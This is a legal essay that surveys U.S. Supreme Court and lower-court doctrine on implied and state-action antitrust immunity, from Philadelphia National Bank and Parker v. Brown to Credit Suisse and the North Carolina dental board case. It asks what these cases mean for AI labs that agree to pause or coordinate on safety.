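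That November, the boards of the second and third largest of Philadelphia's 42 commercial banks approved a merger. The combined bank would have been the largest in the area, with about 36 percent of bank assets. The merger needed approval from the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, and the Bank Merger Act of 1960 required the Comptroller to consider its effect on competition. The Federal Reserve, the deposit insurance agency and the Attorney General all advised that it would substantially lessen competition. The Comptroller approved it anyway, and the Justice Department sued under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

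In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a merger of two banks and held that approval by the Comptroller of the Currency did not give them antitrust immunity. The banks had dropped their immunity argument after the trial court, but the Court addressed it anyway, in a passage that judges still quote. The Bank Merger Act contained no antitrust exemption, although Congress had put exemptions in its aviation, railroad and shipping laws. The Comptroller had to consider competition but did not have to give it any particular weight. He had held no hearing, and the Act did not specifically provide for judicial review of his decision. The committees that reported the bill had said it would leave antitrust law unchanged.

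The Court contrasted the banking agencies with the aviation regulator in *Pan American*. The aviation regulator could enforce a competition standard itself and exempt transactions from antitrust law, while the banking agencies could do neither. *Pan American* therefore offers little support for implied immunity to firms whose regulator lacks those powers.

Bank supervision was intense, but its purpose was to prevent bank failures. Within wide limits, banks chose what to charge for loans and other services and where to do business. The Court added that when the government directly controls unsound competition, firms have a weaker claim that they need private controls as well. By that reasoning, a strict public safety rule for AI would weaken the labs' argument that they must also restrain one another by agreement.

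Congress changed the test for bank mergers three years later. Under the Bank Merger Act of 1966, a merger that harmed competition could go ahead if its benefits to the community clearly outweighed the harm. But Congress did not end antitrust suits over approved mergers. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. First City National Bank of Houston* (1967), the Justice Department had sued to stop two mergers that the Comptroller had approved under the new test.

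### Otter Tail

The Otter Tail Power Company sold electricity in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas, under town franchises that lasted ten to twenty years. When their franchises expired, a few towns voted to set up their own distribution systems, which had to buy power wholesale and usually bring it in over Otter Tail's lines. Otter Tail refused to sell these towns power or to carry it to them from other suppliers, a service known as wheeling. Elbow Lake, Minnesota, built its own generating plant, while Hankinson, North Dakota, gave up its plan and renewed the franchise. The Justice Department sued Otter Tail under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolization.

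In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a utility's claim of antitrust immunity by four votes to three. Otter Tail had argued that the matter belonged to the Federal Power Commission, which could order a utility to connect its lines to another system. The Commission itself had filed a brief asking the Court to reverse the ruling against the company. A regulator's support helps a defendant, but it isn't enough when the statute gives the regulator too little power.

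The Commission could order a connection only after a utility had refused to make one voluntarily. It then had to apply a public-interest standard under which harm to competition was relevant but not decisive. It could not order a utility to transmit another party's power. An early version of the Federal Power Act would have required utilities to do so for anyone who made a reasonable request, but Congress removed that duty to preserve voluntary action. The Court concluded that where firms' dealings depend on "business judgment, and not regulatory coercion", judges should hesitate to find that Congress meant to displace antitrust law.

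Otter Tail also relied on its contract with the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that supplied power in the region. A clause in the contract kept the company's lines closed to towns it had served. The Court rejected this defense, accepting the Solicitor General's point that officials who sign contracts for the government have no power to grant immunity from the Sherman Act.

The trial court had ordered Otter Tail to sell and wheel power to the towns, but only at rates that covered its costs and on terms subject to the Commission's approval. Otter Tail objected that the order might conflict with a future Commission decision. The Supreme Court replied that the conflict was only potential, and that it could decide which decision should prevail if the Commission ever refused a connection and a court then ordered it.

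Two years later, a potential conflict was enough to defeat Gordon's request for an injunction against fixed commissions. The two decisions are partly consistent because Congress had put the SEC in charge of commission rates, and the SEC had spent years revising them, whereas the Power Commission had limited authority over connections and none over wheeling. But the Court also treated uncertainty about a conflict differently. It let the antitrust order against Otter Tail stand and relied on the trial judge to adjust it if a conflict arose, while it ended Gordon's suit.

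In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States*, Justice Stewart, writing for the three dissenters on this point, argued that the majority had misapplied the Sherman Act to a highly regulated natural monopoly, a business that one supplier can run more cheaply than several could. Frontier labs could not easily make that argument, because several of them already compete for the same customers.

### Savings clauses

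Congress can settle the question of immunity in advance by writing a savings clause, which states that a regulatory statute leaves other law in force. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to share their networks with new competitors, but its savings clause clearly stated that nothing in the Act would "modify, impair, or supersede the applicability of any of the antitrust laws".

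In late 1999, competitors complained that Verizon, New York's established telephone company, was leaving many of their orders unfilled. Federal and state regulators investigated, and Verizon paid $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. The day after Verizon settled with the Federal Communications Commission, a New York law firm that bought its local telephone service from AT&T filed a class action against Verizon under section 2 of the Sherman Act.

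In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court said the enforcement scheme of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 was in some respects "a good candidate" for implied immunity, but the Act's savings clause ruled that out. The law firm suing Verizon still lost, because the clause preserved existing antitrust claims without creating new ones. Antitrust law rarely requires a company to help its competitors, and no earlier decision covered a refusal to share services that the company had never offered to the public.

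The Court then considered whether to extend antitrust law to cover Verizon's conduct, and regulation counted against the plaintiff. The two regulators had already penalized Verizon and made it report on its performance daily and weekly. An antitrust court would have added little to that work, and it might have made harmful mistakes in a highly technical field.

Regulation can therefore weaken an antitrust claim without conferring immunity. That would do little to help labs that agreed to pause. The Court was deciding how far to extend a single company's duty to deal with its rivals, and in the same opinion it called collusion "the supreme evil of antitrust". A claim that competitors agreed to limit output would not require extending the law, so a clause like the one in the 1996 Act would preserve it.

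The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, also has a savings clause for antitrust law. The Act set up a system for regulating swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a borrower's default. Defendants in an antitrust case over credit default swaps argued that this system gave them implied immunity. In 2014 a federal court in New York ruled that the savings clause "disarms" this argument, and in 2017 another judge there applied the same reasoning to interest rate swaps. Weinstein (2019) describes both rulings in *Financial Regulation in the (Receding) Shadow of Antitrust*.

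The main securities statutes are older, and their savings clauses do not mention antitrust. The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 each provide that their remedies are "in addition to any and all other rights and remedies". Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's Credit Suisse decision, argued that these words settled the case. He reasoned that the Sherman Act was more than forty years old when Congress wrote them, so antitrust suits were among the remedies they preserved. Thomas acknowledged that some savings clauses name antitrust law, but he thought Congress need not list every kind of lawsuit when it can write "all". He also rejected the view that the clauses preserve only state-law remedies, because the same statutes refer to the states expressly where Congress meant to limit a provision to the states.

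Justice Stephen Breyer answered for the majority in one paragraph. The government had made the same argument in Gordon's case, and the Court had necessarily rejected it when it found immunity. The majority declined to reexamine the argument because nobody had raised it in the lower courts in *Credit Suisse*. Thomas replied that the Court had not analyzed the clauses in any of the earlier opinions, and that a court's silence should not bind later courts.

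Thomas has the better argument on the wording of the securities statutes, which the majority barely discussed, but no other justice joined him. As the law stands, a clause that names antitrust law defeats implied immunity, while the general clauses in the securities statutes do not. The wording of any savings clause in an AI bill would therefore matter a great deal.

### Doubts about relying on the SEC

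In Credit Suisse, Breyer reasoned that antitrust suits would add little, partly because the SEC must consider competition when it makes rules. Weinstein, who used to work in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, doubts that this duty has much practical effect. He quotes Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, who said in 2018 that the agency "rarely invokes competitive concerns" in its rulemaking and oversight. Weinstein says financial regulators lack the staff and expertise for competition work and give it low priority. Competition work can also conflict with their other aims, such as financial stability, and the biggest firms may gain influence over the agency that supervises them.

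Weinstein's main example comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to adopt rules for the clearinghouses and trading platforms that handle swaps, if they found such rules necessary to promote competition or for certain other purposes. In 2010 both agencies proposed limits on who could own and govern these businesses. The Justice Department asked for tougher measures against domination by the big banks, while several financial firms objected that limits were unnecessary. Neither agency had finalized its rules when Weinstein's article appeared in 2019. Weinstein is not a neutral source, because he had signed the Justice Department's comments, but nine years is a long delay for agencies that are supposed to take the place of antitrust courts.

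Weinstein wants regulators to protect competition through ownership limits, which would leave them freer to reduce output or innovation where safety requires it. He does not conclude that antitrust courts should take over. Antitrust law aims at lower prices, higher output and more innovation, and he thinks these may be the wrong goals for potentially harmful products such as tobacco or some derivatives. A similar argument could support a public limit on AI training, but it gives much less support to a limit that competing labs choose for themselves.

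Other critics object to how Breyer weighed the risks. A few months after the decision, David Meyer, then a senior official in the Antitrust Division, said the Court had guarded against the risk that juries would condemn harmless conduct but disregarded the risk that the SEC would miss harmful conduct. Lemley (2010) told a House subcommittee in *Is There Life After Trinko and Credit Suisse?* that regulated firms can exploit the limits that regulation places on normal competition. He argued that antitrust courts have long supervised regulated industries to prevent this.

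In *The case for rebalancing antitrust and regulation*, Shelanski argues that the *Trinko* and *Credit Suisse* decisions reduced antitrust law's reach even where Congress had expressly preserved it, and could leave a regulator to choose between inefficiently strict rules and rules that are too weak. In a passage that Weinstein quotes, Shelanski also objects that Breyer's reasoning in *Credit Suisse* bars suits fully consistent with securities law merely because a court might confuse the forbidden conduct with something the SEC allows. The opinion does not indicate how similar the two must be. In a later article, *Antitrust and Deregulation*, Shelanski proposes that antitrust enforcement should become stronger as regulation becomes weaker, which would mean strong enforcement in an industry with no sector regulator.

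The Federal Trade Commission took a more limited position at the 2010 House hearing, arguing that the Supreme Court's worries about costly and mistaken antitrust suits do not apply when a public agency brings the case. The argument has some merit, since an agency does not sue for treble damages on behalf of a class of customers and can consult the regulator before it files. But the Court has not made that distinction. In the 1975 mutual fund case, the Justice Department brought the suit, and the defendants still won immunity.

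Jablon, Patel and Nurani, lawyers who represent consumers and publicly owned utilities, recommended in 2013 that courts and agencies share responsibility for competition in regulated industries.

The critics may also have overestimated the decision's reach. Rebarber (2011), in *Credit Suisse v. Billing*, defends it as a narrow extension of the earlier securities cases and predicts that courts will not extend it to other industries, even closely regulated ones. She did not expect it to spread within the securities industry either, despite the new regulation after the financial crisis. Kling also welcomes the decision, but because he thinks the immunity is broad.

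### What lower courts have done since 2007

The early record supports Rebarber's prediction. Weinstein's search found 26 decisions between June 2007 and 2018 in which defendants claimed antitrust immunity based on *Credit Suisse*. Courts granted immunity in only five, and two of those were the trial and appeal rulings in a single dispute. The count leaves out plaintiffs who never sued because they expected to lose, and Weinstein concedes that nobody can tell how many there were.

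Two of the rulings came from a dispute over short selling, in which an investor borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. In *Electronic Trading Group v. Banc of America Securities* (2009), the plaintiff accused banks of fixing the fees for borrowing shares. The Second Circuit found all four of Breyer's factors present. The SEC allowed the banks to talk to one another about the availability and price of securities, and the threat of antitrust suits might have discouraged those conversations. The SEC might also have decided later to regulate the fees itself, which the court counted as a potential conflict.

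Another successful immunity claim involved conduct closer to a pause agreement, because the plaintiffs alleged that competitors had jointly stopped doing something. Broker-dealers ran regular auctions for auction rate securities and often bought the securities themselves when there were too few other buyers. In early 2008 almost all of them stopped buying, and on February 13, 87 percent of the auctions failed. The City of Baltimore sued, alleging a conspiracy. In 2010 a federal trial court in New York dismissed the antitrust claim because the SEC had clear authority over the market, was investigating the collapse and permitted some of the contacts among brokers that a jury might have mistaken for a conspiracy. The SEC's investigation led to settlements that required brokers to buy back securities at full value.

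Courts have often refused immunity because the regulator lacked power over the conduct. In *Dahl v. Bain Capital Partners* (2008), the plaintiffs accused private equity firms of colluding when they bought companies with borrowed money. A federal court in Massachusetts found that the securities laws did not govern these private deals, so an antitrust suit could not conflict with them. A court in Washington State refused immunity to companies accused of rigging bids in a takeover contest because the SEC had no authority to prevent such conduct. In a New York case about derivatives sold to local governments, the defendants pointed to regulation by the Internal Revenue Service. The court answered that the agency did not supervise all of the conduct and had referred some allegations of bid rigging to the Justice Department.

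Judges have been even more reluctant to imply immunity outside finance, and have refused it in cases about gas pipelines, horse racing and airfares across the Pacific. A federal court in Nevada let antitrust law apply to the natural gas trade because the Commodity Exchange Act forbade the same conduct and applying both laws took no special expertise. The investors in *Credit Suisse* had lost with much the same argument, so the cases differed in how hard it was to separate forbidden conduct from permitted conduct. The airfare decision came in 2011 from the Northern District of California, where the *Buist* plaintiffs have sued. The judge called the use of implied immunity outside securities law "indisputably rare" and declined to extend it. The ruling does not bind the judge in *Buist*, but the plaintiffs could cite it as persuasive authority.

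Weinstein found one exception outside finance. In 2014, another federal court in California granted immunity over a monopoly in Medicaid managed care in Merced County. A section of the Social Security Act provided for a single managed-care organization there, so the antitrust claim challenged an arrangement that the statute contemplated. The conflict was far more direct than the one in *Credit Suisse*.

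### How much conflict is enough

Kling and the critics agree that immunity requires a regulator with authority over the challenged conduct, and both accept immunity when a plaintiff attacks something the regulator has lawfully ordered or approved. They disagree about conduct the regulator has forbidden or has not yet considered. Kling considers the regulator's active review of the activity enough for immunity, whereas the critics require that the lawsuit actually contradict what the regulator requires or allows.

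Suppose Congress created an agency with real power over frontier labs and wrote no savings clause. The agency encourages the labs to run an incident exchange but forbids them to share launch dates. A customer sues, alleging that the labs passed launch dates to one another in their incident reports. The critics would let the case proceed, since the agency's rules and antitrust law both forbid the alleged conduct. A judge who followed Breyer would first ask whether a jury could reliably tell a warning about a dangerous model from a hint that its launch would be late. If a jury could not, labs might stop sending warnings the agency wanted, and the judge might dismiss the case to prevent that.

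In *Otter Tail*, the Supreme Court waited for an actual conflict between regulation and antitrust law to arise, but in *Credit Suisse* it acted on the risk of one. Lower courts have mostly limited the *Credit Suisse* approach to financial markets where a regulator permits some contacts among competitors and forbids similar ones. To use it, AI labs would have to show that their own regulator made equally fine distinctions.

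## When a state can shield private cooperation

State-action immunity rests on federalism, the constitutional division of power between the national government and the states, so a firm claiming this immunity does not have to show that federal statutes conflict. Congress's silence, which counts against a claim of implied immunity, helps a state because courts presume that Congress did not mean to override the states when the Sherman Act does not mention them. But private firms share in the immunity only if the restraint they follow is the state's own decision, and most of the later cases are about how courts determine whether it is.

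### California's raisin program

In 1940, a single zone in California grew almost all the raisins eaten in the United States and nearly half of the world's crop. The state's Agricultural Prorate Act allowed growers to restrict their sales to keep prices up. Any ten growers could petition for a program. A state commission then held a public hearing, and it could go ahead only if it found the program would prevent waste without giving growers unreasonable profits. The state's Director of Agriculture sat on the commission, and the governor appointed the other eight members.

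If the commission granted the petition, the Director chose a committee from people the growers had nominated, and the committee drafted the program. The commission held a second hearing and could modify the draft before approving it. The program took effect if 65 percent of the growers, owning 51 percent of the acreage, consented. It then bound every grower in the zone, and anyone who sold raisins outside the program committed a crime.

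The program for the 1940 crop let a grower sell only 30 percent of his standard raisins through ordinary commercial channels. Half the crop went into a "stabilization pool", which the committee sold in a way meant to keep the market steady. At least another 20 percent went into a surplus pool for by-products and similar uses. The price growers received rose from $45 a ton to $55 or more as soon as the program began. A grower and packer named Brown, who had already contracted to sell more than 760 tons of that year's raisins, sued to stop state officials from enforcing the program against him.

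In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that California's raisin marketing program would have violated the Sherman Act if the growers had set it up by private agreement. The Court upheld the program because the state had created it and enforced it with criminal penalties. Chief Justice Harlan Stone found nothing in the Act's wording or history to suggest that Congress wanted to restrain state officials carrying out their legislature's instructions. The Act applied to "persons", and its sponsor had told the Senate that it prevented only "business combinations". Stone wrote that courts should not lightly attribute to Congress "an unexpressed purpose to nullify a state's control over its officers and agents".

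The growers' vote was awkward for the state because a majority of competitors had to agree before anyone's sales were limited. Stone treated the vote as a condition that the legislature had attached to its own regulation. On that view, the state had imposed the program on Brown and the majority alike, rather than the majority imposing it on Brown by agreement.

Stone also limited the doctrine in two ways. He assumed that Congress could forbid programs like California's, so the immunity rests on an interpretation of the Sherman Act and Congress can withdraw it. He added that a state cannot give firms immunity by authorizing them to violate the Act or by declaring their conduct lawful. He cited *Northern Securities* (1904), in which a state charter did not protect a company formed to combine competing railroads from antitrust law.

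### The wine-pricing case and the two requirements

*Parker* left open many cases between a program that a state runs and a cartel that a state merely permits, and the Court decided several of them in the 1970s. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Court refused immunity to Virginia's state bar, which enforced a schedule of lawyers' fees, because the state supreme court had not required the fees. Two years later, the Court found Arizona's ban on advertising by lawyers immune because the state's supreme court had a clear policy on such advertising and reexamined the ban when enforcing it.

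The Court drew a general test from these decisions in a case about wine. California required wine producers and wholesalers to file resale prices with the state and forbade wholesalers to charge retailers anything else. If a producer had not set a brand's price by contract, one wholesaler's posted price bound every other wholesaler in the same part of the state. A wholesaler that sold for less could lose its license. In July 1978, the state charged the wholesaler Midcal Aluminum with selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the filed price. Midcal admitted the charge and asked a state court to strike down the pricing system.

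In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court set two requirements for a restraint to have state-action immunity. The state must have "clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed" the restraint as its own policy, and it must actively supervise that policy.

California easily met the first requirement, because its statute openly allowed producers to control resale prices. It failed the second because the state did not set the prices, check whether they were reasonable, regulate the terms of producers' contracts, or monitor the market. It only punished wholesalers who undercut a price that a private company had chosen. Justice Lewis Powell described this as a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over a private price-fixing arrangement.

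State enforcement was therefore not enough. The raisin program and the wine system both kept prices up and had state penalties behind them, but public officials held hearings on the raisin program and could rewrite it, while wine producers did not have to justify their prices to anyone. The Court also noted that a state could lawfully go much further than California had and take over liquor distribution completely, as Virginia did. A state may replace competition with its own control, but it may not give that control to private firms without supervising them.

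The state agency that ran the system accepted the ruling in Midcal's favor, but a trade association of liquor retailers took the case to the Supreme Court. This suggests that retailers benefited from the system.

### What counts as a clear state policy

In *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference v. United States* (1985), the Court held that a state can shield anticompetitive conduct without compelling it. The Court had said in *Goldfarb* that the state must compel the conduct, which, read strictly, would have denied immunity to any voluntary program. The 1985 case involved trucking companies in four southeastern states that had formed bureaus to propose joint rates to state commissions. The states allowed joint proposals but did not require them, and a company could still propose its own rate.

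The Justice Department argued that a state clearly articulates a policy in favor of a practice only if it makes the practice compulsory. The Court disagreed. Under the Department's rule, a state that found joint proposals useful would have had to make every trucker join them, which would have ended whatever price competition remained. Joint proposals also gave the commissions fewer filings to review, so they could spend more time on each.

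Mississippi's legislature had not even mentioned joint proposals, but it had told a state commission to set trucking rates. The Court considered that sufficient because it clearly showed that the legislature wanted a regulator, rather than the market, to determine those rates. The Court did not expect a legislature to foresee and approve every step by which an agency and an industry would arrive at a price.

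A state can, however, regulate a company closely without having any policy about competition in a neighboring market. Detroit Edison, an electric utility, supplied its customers with light bulbs at no separate charge under a tariff that Michigan's utility commission had approved. A drugstore owner who sold bulbs sued, and the Court refused immunity in *Cantor v. Detroit Edison* (1976). The Court later cited the case as an example in *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992), observing that Michigan could regulate its utilities without authorizing a monopoly in light bulbs.

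A hospital merger in Georgia tested how much a court may infer from a broad grant of power. A 1941 statute let cities and counties set up public hospital authorities and gave them 27 listed powers, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System, Inc* (2013). One was the power to acquire hospitals. The authority for Albany and the surrounding county bought Phoebe Putney Memorial Hospital and later leased it for $1 a year to a nonprofit it had created. The authority then planned to buy the county's only other hospital, two miles away. Together, the two hospitals allegedly provided 86 percent of the acute care sold to commercial health plans in six counties, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq.

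The FTC sued to stop the purchase. The federal appeals court in Atlanta found it immune because a legislature that lets public bodies buy hospitals can foresee that some purchases will reduce competition. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously in *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013). As the law firm Jones Day explained in *US Supreme Court Reverses State Action Decision* (2013), the Court thought the lower court had applied foreseeability too loosely. Georgia had given the authorities the same general corporate powers that any company has. A public body can usually buy a hospital without harming competition, for instance where the hospital has no rival nearby or has several, so the power to buy one is little evidence that the state wants a monopoly.

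Georgia also barred the authorities from running hospitals for profit and let them charge only enough to cover their costs and build reasonable reserves. These limits gave patients some protection from monopoly prices, but the Court did not read them as a decision to displace competition.

After *Phoebe Putney*, a court asks whether the loss of competition is the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the power that the legislature granted. Mississippi's trucking law met this test because truckers no longer compete freely on price once a commission sets the rates, but under Georgia's law the loss of competition was only one of many possible results. A statute that authorized AI companies in general terms to cooperate on safety would look more like Georgia's.

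Under the test, a legislature does not have to say outright that it intends to harm competition, but the Court said the state must have "foreseen and implicitly endorsed" the harm. *Opinion recap* (Denniston, 2013) points out that the Court did not explain how a legislature endorses something implicitly. A cautious legislature can avoid this uncertainty by naming the joint conduct it wants to allow.

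### Supervision that the state actually carries out

Even an explicit policy leaves much for private parties to decide. For example, a state may allow insurers to agree on rates without specifying what those rates should be. The insurers then set the rates themselves and have a strong incentive to set them high. Active supervision is meant to ensure that a public official has considered and accepted the rates.

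*Patrick v. Burget* (1988) arose from a dispute among doctors in Astoria, Oregon. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon, turned down a partnership in the local clinic and opened a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic then took part in a hospital review that threatened his right to treat patients at the only hospital in town. Oregon required hospitals to hold these peer reviews, in which doctors judge other doctors' competence. Patrick resigned from the hospital's staff before the review ended and sued the doctors for using the review to destroy a competitor.

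The doctors claimed immunity because state officials oversaw peer review. The Court found that state health officials could check that a hospital had a review process, but that no official could overturn its decision about a particular doctor. The doctors also pointed to the state courts, but those courts did little more than ask whether a hospital had followed reasonable procedures. The Court held that state officials must "have and exercise power" to review particular anticompetitive acts and to disapprove those that conflict with state policy.

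The doctors warned that nobody would take part in peer review if it could lead to treble damages. The Court replied that they should take this argument to Congress. Congress had already passed a law in 1986 that protects many peer reviewers from damages, but it came too late to help Patrick's opponents. A court would give the same reply to AI labs that sought immunity by arguing that their cooperation was too valuable to put at risk.

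In Oregon the officials lacked the power to intervene. The Court considered the harder case, in which officials have the power but do not use it, in a dispute over title insurance, which protects a buyer or lender against the risk that someone else has a claim to a property. Before issuing a policy, the insurer searches the public records and examines the history of ownership. In several states, competing insurers fixed the price of this work through rating bureaus, private bodies that the state had licensed to set joint rates.

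The bureaus filed their rates with the state's insurance office. Under an arrangement lawyers call a negative option, the rates took effect automatically unless the office rejected them within a fixed period, such as 30 days. In 1985 the FTC charged six of the country's largest title insurers with price fixing. The FTC conceded that the states had a clear policy of allowing joint rates, so the question was whether anyone had supervised those rates.

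An administrative judge had examined what officials actually did in four states. Wisconsin's insurance office approved a rate filing in 1971 but did not get the supporting data it had asked for until 1978. When the bureau asked for an 11 percent increase in 1981, officials checked the accuracy of its data but not whether the insurers' expenses were reasonable, and one official testified that a real review was impossible without checking the expenses. The office skimmed another filing in 1982. In Montana, officials let the bureau's only major filing take effect immediately on condition that it send more profit data later, and the judge found no evidence that it ever did.

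Connecticut had done somewhat more. An official testified that he had carefully reviewed a request for a 20 percent increase and discussed it with the bureau, but that he had no authority to question some expenses that seemed high. Arizona was legally required to examine its bureau every five years but never did. It also announced a comprehensive investigation that it did not carry out.

The appeals court had granted immunity in all four states. It thought a state needed only a program with staff, money and legal authority that showed "some basic level of activity". The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the "mere potential for state supervision" cannot replace a decision by the state. If private firms set a price and the state can veto it, the firms must show that officials took the steps needed to determine the details of the price. The Court found no active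 supervision in Wisconsin or Montana and told the appeals court to reconsider the other two states.

A court applying this test asks only whether state officials used enough independent judgment to make the price the state's own, not whether the state regulates well. Firms therefore remain immune even when the state approves a foolish or excessive price. They are not immune when a filing takes effect because no official read it, since the firms then set the price by themselves.

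The Court had treated an unused power differently in the 1975 mutual fund case, where the SEC's long inaction supported implied immunity. The results differ because the doctrines have different purposes. In the mutual fund case, the Court was protecting a federal agency's freedom to permit a practice, and an antitrust suit would have interfered with that freedom whether or not the agency had acted. In *Ticor*, the Court was trying to determine who had made a decision, and an unused power is poor evidence that the state made it. The SEC had also studied the mutual fund industry closely, so its inaction was better evidence of a choice.

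Kennedy did not rule out negative options altogether. The trucking bureaus in *Southern Motor Carriers* had operated under one. In that case, however, the government had conceded that the states supervised the bureaus, and a trial court had found that officials regularly held hearings on the proposed rates. Kennedy also left room for states that review a sample of filings or control prices by setting a rate of return, and he wrote that an occasional lapse would not necessarily defeat immunity.

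By then the title insurers had lost much of their interest in the outcome. They had abandoned the rating bureaus between 1981 and 1985 because private plaintiffs kept suing them for treble damages.

### The North Carolina dentists

Until 2015, a state agency could plausibly argue that the active supervision rule applied only to private firms and not to an agency that was itself part of the state. The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners made that argument. State law called it "the agency of the State for the regulation of the practice of dentistry". Six of its eight members had to be practicing dentists, elected by the state's other dentists. The other two were a dental hygienist and a consumer. No public official could remove an elected member.

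Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s and earned substantial fees from it. By 2003, people who were not dentists were offering the service for less, often at kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the state's dental board. Few warned of harm to customers, and most objected mainly to the low prices. The board put one of its dentist members in charge of an investigation, and its hygienist and consumer members took no part. The board's chief operations officer said that the board was "going forth to do battle" with the nondentists.

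Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters on its official letterhead to teeth-whitening providers and manufacturers. Many of the letters ordered the recipient to stop practicing dentistry, warned that doing so without a license was a crime, and stated or strongly implied that whitening teeth was dentistry. The board also persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn cosmetologists against offering the service, and suggested that mall operators consider expelling the whitening kiosks. Nondentists then stopped whitening teeth in North Carolina.

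The state's dental statute did not mention teeth whitening. The board could have adopted a formal rule covering it, with the approval of a commission appointed by the legislature, or asked a court for an order against a particular provider. It sent letters instead, which avoided both kinds of review, and state officials may not have known about its campaign.

The FTC charged the board with unfair competition in 2010. The board defended its letters as a public safety measure, but the FTC found extensive evidence that nondentists could whiten teeth safely. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a state board needs active supervision if a controlling number of its decision-makers take part in the market it regulates. This holding decided the case because the parties had assumed that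 the state had a clear policy, and the board did not claim that anyone had supervised it.

Kennedy, who again wrote the opinion, said that the need for supervision depends on the risk that people in a market will pursue their own interests, and that a state does not remove that risk by calling them an agency. He compared such a board to a private trade association with government powers. He wrote that professionals may sincerely confuse their profession's standards with its profits, and he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

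Some public bodies do not need supervision to be immune. A legislature is immune when it passes a law, and so is a state supreme court when it makes rules for lawyers, because both act as the state itself. A city must show a clear state policy but does not need active supervision, since it answers to voters, has many responsibilities and is unlikely to be running a price-fixing scheme. Once a public body qualifies for immunity, a plaintiff cannot defeat that immunity by alleging corrupt motives. The Court decided this in a 1991 case about billboards in Columbia, South Carolina, where a newcomer accused the city of conspiring with an established local company. Kennedy drew on that case to argue that if courts will not examine motives afterwards, they must be strict about who receives immunity in the first place.

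The Court would not describe an ideal system of supervision, because none existed in North Carolina to evaluate. It listed four minimum requirements:

1. The supervisor must review the substance of the anticompetitive decision as well as the procedure that led to it.
2. The supervisor must have the power to veto or change particular decisions so that they fit state policy.
3. The supervisor must actually use its authority, because the possibility of supervision is not enough.
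4. The supervisor must not be an active participant in the market.

Beyond that, the standard is flexible. The state's review must give a "realistic assurance" that the restraint serves state policy and not just the interests of the people who imposed it, but the state does not have to manage a board from day to day or approve everything it does.

### Deference to states or protection from industry capture

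The justices who dissented in these cases thought the majority was weakening the federalism it claimed to respect. In the dental case, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, wrote that *Parker* exempts state agencies and that the dental board was a state agency, so "that is the end of the matter". He noted that many states already had medical and dental boards in 1890, when Congress passed the Sherman Act, and often staffed them with practitioners. He argued that Congress would then have regarded licensing dentists as entirely the states' business, and was unlikely to have meant to subject such boards to antitrust law without mentioning them.

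Alito also cited *Parker* against the majority. The program in that case existed to benefit California's raisin growers, who petitioned for it, nominated the committee that drafted it and voted on whether it would take effect. He argued that the growers would have lost if the Court had asked in 1943 whether the industry had captured its regulator.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the growers, though very influential, did not control the commission that held hearings on their program and could modify it. The U.S. Supreme Court had already relied on that oversight in *Midcal* to explain why the raisin program was immune, so the program would have a good chance of passing the test that the dental board failed. Alito's historical argument is stronger, and Kennedy did not really answer it. But it shows only that Congress accepted boards that license dentists, not that it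 accepted boards that drive out a cheaper service their legislature had never mentioned.

People who worry about industry capture saw the dental decision as overdue. Truth on the Market's *The Supreme Court Puts the Bite on Special Interest Dental Regulations* (2015), a commentary published on the day of the ruling, called it a significant blow against "protectionist rent-seeking", meaning the use of regulation to earn profits that competition would remove. On this view, a business that wants to get rid of its competitors can get more from a friendly licensing board than from a secret cartel, because the board can threaten them with prosecution.

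Alito objected that the Court had chosen a "rather crude test" for capture, though he did not deny that licensing boards often protect their own profession. An industry can also influence officials who have never worked in it, through lobbying or the prospect of a later job, and the Court's rule does not address that. He also listed questions the Court had left open: whether a "controlling number" means a majority, whether a dentist who stops practicing during a term on the board is still an active participant in the market, and whether the result would change if most of the board's dentists did not whiten teeth.

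States have disagreed about how much deference they want. In *Ticor*, Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states urged the Court to reject the insurers' broad version of immunity, while California, Colorado, Nebraska and South Dakota sided with the insurers. In *Phoebe Putney*, Faegre Drinker reports, 20 states filed a brief supporting the FTC. That so many states argued for narrow immunity weakens the claim that federalism requires a broad one. States regulate many industries without wanting to suspend competition in them. If courts found immunity wherever a state had some kind of program, a legislature could authorize a cartel by accident, and voters would blame it for prices it never meant to approve.

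The most persuasive objection to active supervision is that it can be unfair to the firms. In her *Ticor* dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor imagined a company that did the same thing in two states with identical laws. If officials in one state read its filing and officials in the other did not, the company would be immune in the first and would owe treble damages in the second. It could not control how hard the officials worked, and it might not learn what they had done until a plaintiff called them as witnesses. Chief Justice William Rehnquist added that firms would therefore stay out of these regulatory programs, leaving states with fewer ways to regulate.

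Scalia agreed with most of this but still voted against the insurers. He expected the majority's standard to cause uncertainty and litigation, and he thought some state programs would disappear because nobody would risk joining them. He accepted those consequences because he doubted that private collusion under a state program should be immune at all. His vote for the dental board 23 years later is consistent with this doubt, because he regarded the board as part of the state.

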